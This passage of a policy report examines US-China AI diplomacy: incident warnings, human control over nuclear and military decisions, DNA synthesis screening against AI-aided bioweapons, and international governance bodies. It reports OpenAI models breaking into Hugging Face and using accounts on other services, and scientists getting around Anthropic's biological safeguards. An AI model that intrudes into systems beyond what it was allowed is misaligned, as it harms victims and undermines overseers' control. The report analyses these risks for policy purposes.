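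Bessent and He Lifeng would still be useful in a crisis, because they could discuss what to do once their staff had exchanged the facts. To reduce the risk of another unanswered call, the governments could keep warnings voluntary but promise to acknowledge every message within an hour, since an acknowledgement reveals nothing and commits neither side to a position.

### Secrets, false alarms and propaganda

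A warning can reveal software flaws that hackers could exploit. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face partly through flaws that nobody had known about. If Washington had described those flaws to Beijing before companies fixed them, Chinese hackers could have used them elsewhere. But a warning doesn't need to describe the flaws. The victim mainly needs to know which of its systems the intruder reached and which accounts it used. The governments could share the flaws once fixes were available.

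It is harder to hide what a warning implies about a model's abilities. If an American company's unreleased model can break into well-defended networks by itself, any honest notice about an accident would reveal this to Beijing. The company may prefer to keep quiet, and its government may agree. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face are easier to disclose, because the victim already has much of the evidence.

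False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Early reports are often wrong or incomplete. A week after its first statement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. If a government waits for a complete account, it will send it too late, but if it forwards every suspicion, the other government will learn to ignore its messages. It would help to label each notice as suspected or confirmed and correct it on a fixed schedule. Elmgren and Koh also recommend regular exchanges outside emergencies, which would let each side learn what the other's ordinary messages look like.

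Governments could also use warnings as propaganda, since officials already cite AI incidents in public arguments. Brown reports that Bessent cited a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and said it had helped Beijing realise how powerful the technology was. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. If either government expects the other to use its private warnings against it in public, it will be slower to send them.

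The governments could agree to keep a notice confidential for, say, 30 days, except for details that a victim needs to protect itself. Neither could enforce the agreement, but either could stop sending warnings if the other broke it. That threat would be a weak deterrent until the channel had delivered a useful warning.

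## Is there a limit on AI in nuclear and other military decisions?

The two governments have put one limit on military AI in writing. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Bessent described a second understanding, that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, but neither government released a text after the talks. Neither statement clearly covers the work before a decision, such as detecting an attack or picking a target, and both militaries want to use AI for more of that work.

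### The Lima statement

The White House published its account of the Lima meeting as *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). About four hours later, it published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which a spokesperson added more detail.

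| | Nuclear weapons | Other military AI |
|---|---|---|
| White House | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" |
| Chinese readout | "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Absent |
| Chinese spokesperson | Same words as the White House | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" |

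Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, although it comes in a passage about AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) makes the link explicit by referring to human control "instead of AI".

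China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes, so the sentence was a diplomatic success for Biden. It was also an easy promise to keep, because no president or party leader wants software to start a nuclear war without human approval.

### What Lima leaves out

Suppose a country's satellites detect what might be a missile launch.

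1. Software decides whether the heat signal looks like a missile.
2. Analysts compare it with radar and intelligence reports, and estimate what is coming and where it will land.
3. Military staff give the leader a short list of responses, with targets for each.
4. The leader decides.
5. Crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out.

The Lima statement clearly covers only the fourth step. AI could do nearly all of the first three steps, and the leader would still make the decision, but would have only minutes and would rely mostly on information from the AI.

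People have already had to catch this kind of error. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and told his superiors so. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov intervened at the second step, which the Lima wording does not mention.

American policy was already broader than the Lima statement. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. "Informing" could extend to actions in the first three steps, although officials could argue about which actions are critical. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said AI should help nuclear commanders make better decisions but should never make the decisions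 itself.

China publishes much less than the United States about how it would make a nuclear decision. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", in which China would fire back before the first missiles landed. If the reports are right, Chinese leaders will depend more on fast automated warning than they did when they planned to absorb an attack before responding.

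### Has either government gone further?

Five weeks after the Lima meeting, Biden signed a defence law in which Congress stated that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards. One of these is the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires "positive human actions". The law sets no penalty. The principle is much older than the meeting, so the meeting deserves little credit for it. No comparable Chinese law is public.

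Trump and Xi did not repeat the Lima sentence in the results of their September 2026 summit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes minor items, such as two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, but does not mention nuclear command or military AI. It says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

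In the summer of 2026, Asia Society still called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. In October, Chinese state television cited both parts of the statement in a programme about the new AI dialogue. This suggests Beijing still regards the statement as valid, though a television programme is not an official reaffirmation. The statement counts as a commitment on the five-level scale.

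### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, back from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a wider limit. AsiaOne carried a Reuters report in which he put it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

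The first of these promises covers every decision, however small. Neither country's navy could keep it, because both have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, which may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The second applies only to major actions but forbids AI from carrying them out autonomously. The third is the weakest, because it could allow a person to launch an operation and let AI carry out the rest.

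Only the American side appears to have described this agreement. Xinhua's Russian-language account of the meeting includes Xi's call for human control of AI but does not connect it with weapons. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent probably did not invent the conversation, since the idea is close to what Xi says in public. But a Treasury secretary's summary on television is weak evidence that China promised anything in particular.

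A written version would first have to define "major". The size of an operation is a poor test, because a single drone that fired on a coastguard ship near Taiwan could start a war. A better definition would include any attack on the other country's forces, territory, satellites or command networks.

"Involved" is harder to define. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* sets out the three levels of autonomy that the Pentagon uses. A person has some part in all of them:

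| Type of weapon | What the person does | Is a person "involved"? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, or "in the loop" | Chooses the targets | Yes |
| Operator-supervised, or "on the loop" | Watches, and can stop an attack | Yes, if the person has time to react |
| Autonomous | Switches the weapon on, after which it finds and attacks targets | Arguably, because a person launched it |

To restrict anyone, the United States and China would have to specify what the person responsible must do and when. They could require a commander to see the evidence before approving each attack on the other country, and to have enough time to refuse. They would also have to bar the weapon from firing if the commander did not answer.

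### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The United States has a written policy on autonomous weapons, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires rigorous testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department says some weapons need an extra review by senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them.

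The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is more human control than the text requires, since it calls only for "appropriate" judgement and allows weapons that choose their own targets.

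The directive also excludes cyber operations and any system that is not a weapon. The latter exclusion could cover an AI program that recommends targets to a human pilot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, which would help close this gap.

According to Chinese state television, CNN reported in September 2026 that American forces had almost boarded a merchant ship on the high seas because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. State television said the chatbot had identified the cargo as nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that an analyst had used AI to produce it. State television has an interest in publicising American failures, but the programme quoted CNN's reporter. An analyst had handled the report and other people had prepared to act on it,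 so people were "involved" well before anyone caught the mistake. The directive's rules on weapon design would not have covered the chatbot, because a chatbot that analyses intelligence isn't a weapon.

In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Regular reviews make sense when AI is changing quickly, but according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one aim of the memorandum was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

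Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June to ask how he would reduce the risks if the revised autonomous weapons policy shortened testing or limited commanders' use of their own judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described officials as hurrying to meet the 90-day deadline. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested that the update might relax the thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk uses. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon finished the revision in time.

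### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in early 2026 was partly about who should set such limits. Anthropic would not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which it considered today's AI too unreliable to control. Hegseth wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations.

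Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. That summer, Asia Society still described the company's "ongoing tussles" with the Pentagon.

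The early court decisions concerned the government's treatment of a supplier and did not settle whether the military may use AI in autonomous weapons. OpenAI's contract left that question to the government. The terms OpenAI published bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, so loosening it could also weaken OpenAI's limit.

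The Pentagon is right that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how a country fights. But Congress has not written a general rule on autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon largely sets its own limits and can change them without a vote.

### What is known about Chinese military AI

China has no public equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders rely on patents, purchasing notices and research papers. In October 2025 Reuters used such records to report that Chinese military researchers and suppliers were working on robot dogs that hunt in packs, drone swarms that track targets, and planning tools built on DeepSeek's models. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for conventional planners.

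These records show what the Chinese armed forces want and what their suppliers promise, but they are much weaker evidence of what units can use in a war. Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2024 that Chinese military writers had worried in their own journals about whether they could trust AI systems in combat. Those worries give China's armed forces a practical reason to keep people in charge, regardless of what Xi agreed with Trump.

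China's definition of the weapons it would ban is also very narrow. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it listed five features that a prohibited weapon would have. One was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and another was that it could learn to go beyond what people expected. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban would not affect most military AI.

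### Declarations that one or both governments avoided

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. The first version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that clause before issuing the final text in November. Dozens of countries endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding, but China did not.

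A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has produced its own non-binding texts. At the UN, most countries have voted for resolutions urging progress on autonomous weapons.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
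| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China accepted the general appeal in The Hague but avoided the more detailed texts that followed. The Seoul blueprint restored the call for human control over nuclear decisions, and Xi accepted that principle in Lima two months later, so he may have objected less to the principle than to joining an American-backed process. The United States changed its position more clearly, promoting such texts under Biden and rejecting them under Trump. The UN talks in Geneva that could produce a treaty work by consensus, so either country can block one.

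### Why nobody could check the promise

Arms inspectors can count missiles or measure a launcher, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it will wait for a person's approval, because that may depend on a software setting. Its owner could show them the safe setting and change it after they leave. To verify the setting, inspectors would need continuing access to the software and command networks, which are among the secrets each military most wants to keep from the other.

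Even after an attack, the wreckage of a drone can't show whether a commander approved the strike. The attacker could produce a record of the approval, but the record could be forged. Limits on AI development are also hard to verify, but development at least requires large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, while changing a weapon so that it can strike without a person's approval may require neither.

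### Approving too fast to think

A military could also technically keep the promise while defeating its purpose. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,200 targets in one night, and five officers work eight hours each to review them. They have two minutes per target, enough for a rough check. If the system improves and proposes 12,000, they have 12 seconds for each, so a person still approves every strike but mostly has to trust the system.

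The number of mistakes also grows. If 2 percent of the recommendations are wrong, officers who approve everything will authorise 24 mistaken strikes on the first night and 240 on the second. The recommendations are right 98 percent of the time on both nights, which encourages officers to stop checking them.

Something similar happened with much simpler technology in the 2003 Iraq war, when an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both men on board. An American review of the Patriot later found that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. Requiring human approval did not prevent the mistake. An officer's second look apparently did stop the boarding of the merchant ship, but that officer had time to ask where the information came from.

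Speed also makes it risky to give people that time. If one side pauses for two minutes before each strike and the other does not, the slower side may lose weapons during the pause. Each military then has a reason to shorten the human check, even if both would prefer to keep it.

### Can an uncheckable promise still help?

Supporters of such promises point out that a country's own officers, lawyers and engineers read them, even if foreigners can't check compliance. If a rule requires human approval, engineers have to build in a screen, a secure link and a way to abort the attack, and these are hard to remove quietly. An officer can also cite the rule when a superior wants to skip the check. Directive 3000.09 has applied this principle since 2012 by making human judgement and testing part of a weapon's design.

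A public promise is also more politically damaging to break, because allies and rivals can quote it. In January 2022 the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France said in a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and put its nuclear forces on higher alert. The statement did not prevent either action, but other governments could criticise Russia in words it had recently endorsed.

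This argument is stronger for Lima than for what Bessent described. Lima produced agreed wording that officials can write into plans and leaders can quote. Bessent gave his account in a television interview, which engineers can't use as a design requirement, and Xi can easily say that he promised something else. A limit is also needed more outside nuclear command, because leaders already want to keep nuclear decisions for themselves but may gain from letting machines act faster in a conventional war.

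Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could put Bessent's limit in writing there and define "major" and "involved". They could also extend the Lima commitment to the warnings and assessments that inform a nuclear decision, which American policy covered in 2022. Neither government would have to open a command centre to inspectors, and both militaries could plan around clear limits.

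## What is being done about AI-aided biological weapons?

In November 2026 the White House issued rules on who may sell synthetic DNA to researchers with federal life sciences funding. They take full effect in October 2027 and don't bind anyone else. Chinese bodies have warned about AI-aided biological and chemical weapons, but China appears to have no rule that specifically makes DNA suppliers check their orders. Neither government has reported discussing the subject with the other.

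The danger of AI-aided biological weapons is a good test of whether the two governments act on their warnings. Both have named it in official documents, and neither gains if terrorists release a disease. Their rivalry gives them reasons to resist limits on powerful models or military AI, but hardly any reason to let a stranger buy the DNA of a dangerous virus.

### How much do current models help?

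Researchers disagree, partly because they measure different things. In early 2026 Scale AI and SecureBio published a study in which people with little biology training answered biosecurity questions on a computer. Those who could use leading AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet.

The research group Active Site ran a harder test, in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. About 5 percent of those who could use AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those who could use only the internet, so the models made no clear difference. The models helped people find the right answer much more than they helped them get an experiment to work.

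The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for newer ones. Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro a year later and found that it might help people troubleshoot laboratory work, which is where the novices in the trial struggled.

Real misuse is also hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had got around its biological safeguards. But the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that these people were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they meant harm. The case shows that safeguards can be bypassed, but not that a model has brought anyone closer to a weapon.

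In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) doubts that better designs matter much. Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, and as likely to infect the attacker as the target, and that AI doesn't change this. As evidence, Lewis says nobody has used such a weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. This leaves out Japan's attacks on Chinese cities during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The risk of infection would also do little to deter a group whose members are willing to die.

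The evidence doesn't show that a chatbot can enable a beginner to make a biological weapon, but it justifies inexpensive precautions that would be useful even if the sceptics are right.

### Why check the DNA order?

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies that make it. Suppliers that screen orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening doesn't depend on whether the customer got the sequence from ChatGPT, a downloaded Chinese model or a textbook, so it still works after someone has stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model.

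AI can weaken sequence screening by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that two of four recently updated screening programs still detected such sequences reliably, and that the other two improved after further upgrades. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes another approach, which is to put a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins. Google DeepMind has shown that it can do this without spoiling the proteins' function. Unlike screening, the watermark helps only if the developer of the design tool adds it.

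### Three American promises

Trump or his administration made three sets of promises about biological weapons in 2025.

| Promise | Deadline | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May order: new screening rules for federally funded buyers | 3 August 2025 | Issued on 5 November 2026 |
| May order: a strategy for everyone else, and a proposal for any law it needs | 1 November 2025 | Neither appears to be public |
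| July AI Action Plan: compulsory screening for institutions with federal research money | None | Covered by the November rules, for life sciences funding |
| July AI Action Plan: a way for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers | None | No public sign of one |
| July AI Action Plan: government tests of AI risks to national security, including biological ones | None | CAISI tests models that companies volunteer |
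| September UN speech: an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention | None | No published design |

### The screening rules

American screening of nucleic acid synthesis began as voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the Biden administration made it a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to the US health department's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but they took 18 months. His order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. Although Trump wanted stricter checks, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the future of screening after the order as uncertain.

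The new rules are stricter than the old ones. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with a system that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
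- report flagged orders to the authorities
- keep its records for at least eight years

Under the 2024 rules, suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, NIST will now test them, and the health department will publish a list of those that qualify. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately, for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

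This ranks on the five-level scale as a binding rule without evidence of use. It is also one of the few measures in either country that would make an attack physically harder, no matter what the attacker had learned from an AI model.

### Where screening fails

The largest gap is the private market, where a company or individual who takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. According to the rules' preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that don't screen.

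Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the new US rules on synthetic DNA but worries about their 50-nucleotide minimum, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises reporting by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that the rules leave out the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to buy those back, but don't have to. Gronvall also notes that DNA can be altered without making it from scratch.

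A supplier also sees only its own orders, so a customer refused by one company can try another. The information sharing in the Action Plan would help. Under the new rules, suppliers report to federal authorities such as the FBI, but it is unclear whether one supplier will learn of another's warning.

NIST may also lack the money to do its work. It has to write the standards, test the screeners and maintain the list of dangerous sequences, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he is unsure whether NIST will get the money.

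Congress could close the domestic gap. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes a letter of 3 June 2026 in which scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. The Congressional Research Service reports that AI companies joined them. Major American DNA suppliers also support a law for the whole market, which would stop less careful rivals from undercutting them. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are pending but will lapse when this Congress ends. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into one bill that the next Congress can pass early.

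Even a complete American screening system would not stop foreign suppliers from selling unscreened nucleic acids elsewhere. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) suggests that screening could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to meet American standards to sell to American customers. That is plausible for large exporters, but a small supplier with no American customers would have no reason to change.

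*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a goal of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. Because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't, Sentinel Bio also wants policies that make it hard for an attacker to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

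### What the American rules leave to AI developers

The Congressional Research Service notes that the November rules put duties on suppliers and their customers, but "not necessarily" on developers of AI models or biological design tools. The main duty of large frontier developers is still to plan for the risk of AI-aided biological weapons, as California's SB 53 requires.

A separate White House policy, issued in July 2026, ten months after the deadline set by the same May order, restricts dangerous research on pathogens. It covers a laboratory that plans to create a dangerous agent from a computer design. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including building the model that produced the design, unless a "country of concern" or similar entity takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White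 House science office will also convene a group of agencies to follow developments in AI and biology.

The Action Plan's promise of government testing is the hardest to judge, because CAISI depends on developers' cooperation and has reportedly had to stop publishing its evaluations.

### Trump's promise at the United Nations

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system for checking whether they comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". Talks on verification have mostly stalled since 2001, when the United States rejected a proposal that had taken years to negotiate.

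Verification is hard because much of the equipment also has peaceful uses. Lewis recalls that earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries.

Trump therefore surprised diplomats on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not describe the system or set a date.

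*A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, reports that the White House then published no plan and the American delegation submitted no working paper to the convention's meetings that December. On 15 December Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help countries fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and improve DNA screening. He mentioned verification again at the end, without linking it to AI.

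Countries were still negotiating over verification in August 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that they had only five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027. There is no sign that the United States has given the other countries a design for the AI system Trump pledged.

Even a working system would mainly address the danger from governments, since terrorist groups don't file declarations or admit inspectors. DiNanno's suggestion about DNA screening was more relevant to terrorism than the system Trump had promised.

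### What China has said and what it requires

The Chinese government's clearest high-level statement concerns chemicals. In an arms control white paper of 27 November 2025, it called the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses "increasingly prominent". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, this appears to be the first policy document from the central government itself to highlight that danger. The white paper's section on biological weapons does not mention AI. Chinese bodies had raised AI and biology elsewhere, so the newsletter suggests that Beijing may have focused on chemicals simply to advertise a workshop on AI and chemicals that it had hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog.

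In September 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China flagged risks from AI and biology alongside loss of control, as AI Safety in China reported on the 10th. There is no sign that it has since added questions about pathogens to its filing test. The AI Safety Governance Framework covers AI-aided biological weapons but is still voluntary.

Chinese scholars have also explained how the country's open-weight models could add to the risk. Xiao Xi of Jilin University warns that models with their safeguards removed can make dangerous biological materials easier to obtain and reconstruct. Yet the state research institute CAICT left biological and chemical weapons out of its 58-page AI safety report in November 2025.

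China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, places some control on DNA suppliers. Buyers must register equipment and biological agents that appear on a government list, and individuals may not own them. This makes purchases traceable, but the law does not generally require suppliers to check each DNA order. Some suppliers screen orders voluntarily. GenScript, which has large operations in China, belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders and customers under a common protocol.

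Model developers have no specific duty to test for biological misuse either, although the compulsory ethics reviews could catch a dangerous project.

Chinese officials often point to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten voluntary principles for scientists published in 2021. Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote them with the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies that also endorsed them. Universities and scientific societies can use them to write their own codes of conduct. There is no register of who follows them and no penalty for those who don't. They also predate ChatGPT and contain no rules for AI models. Their main value here is in showing that American and Chinese experts have been able to agree on a text about biosecurity.

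### Have the two governments discussed it?

The published accounts of the AI dialogue and the leaders' meetings do not mention biological or chemical weapons. Bessent's wish to keep models away from nonstate actors comes closest. Officials may have raised the subject in private, but they have announced nothing about it. The most specific public proposal is still Amodei's, which is to ban the use of AI to make such weapons.

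Lewis wrote in August that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, and that it might use negotiations to slow the United States down. The dialogue held its first session three weeks later, which weakens the claim that China is unwilling to talk seriously. The worry about slowing the United States down is reasonable for limits on models, but much less so for DNA screening, which would not slow either country's AI companies.

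The two governments could start with the suppliers. Each could let the other's testers place harmless trial orders to find out which companies check them. Neither would have to open a laboratory or a model to foreign inspectors. They would need to keep the results private, because an attacker could use a published list of companies that failed to choose a supplier.

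## Do the two governments back any international arrangement?

China has supported most of the main international statements and bodies on AI since 2023, and in July 2026 it founded its own organisation. The United States under Trump has rejected global governance of AI, although it endorsed a mild summit declaration in February 2026. None of these arrangements is known to require either government to test a dangerous model, delay its release or report an accident.

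### Three summits

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the EU, at the first AI summit, in England in November 2023. It is the closest thing they have to a shared list of AI dangers. The signatories warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially concerned about hacking and biotechnology, and also mentioned unintended problems in controlling the models. But they promised only to keep working together on these risks, and the declaration has no legal force.

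Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States announced the government institutes that now test models. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular scientific review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused. Britain refused too, partly because it thought the statement did too little on national security. So a government could refuse to sign and still take the dangers seriously.

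Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit a year later. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying on the last day, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States and China then endorsed the closing declaration, along with more than 80 other governments. The declaration relies on voluntary projects, so the United States conceded little by endorsing it.

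*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, blames Western countries for moving safety down the international agenda, noting that the Paris and New Delhi summits concentrated on development, innovation and investment. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because China also wanted more attention to development. The report itself welcomes a future in which governments discuss how to make AI affordable as well as how to prevent risks.

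### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence but do not tell governments which policies to adopt. Its mandate excludes military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI.

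China endorsed both bodies that September. In the same week, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to AI Safety in China. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

The panel has since produced a useful brief on loss of control. The brief, issued on 21 September 2026, covers AI agents and uses the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that the panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The panel took about two months to turn an American company's accident into an assessment any government could read, but it can't require OpenAI or a Chinese developer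 to hand over records.

The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the Americans argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. The Chinese presented their cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries.

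| Arrangement | United States | China | What it requires | What has come of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Cooperation, with no legal duty | Regular scientific reports |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Nothing binding | A foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nothing binding | Voluntary projects |
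| UN scientific panel | Voted against its members | Voted for its members | No duty to act on its findings | A brief on loss of control |
| UN Global Dialogue | Took part, but rejects global governance | Supports it | Nothing binding | One full session |

The United States was less hostile to the UN's work on AI in 2024, when it and China co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on the subject. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity.

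### China's new organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Twelve of the founders are in Asia and 10 are in Africa, according to TNW. Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia also signed.

Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed at the end of July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China had just become the first of them to ratify the agreement, through a vote of its legislature, and WAICO was still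 preparing to become fully operational.

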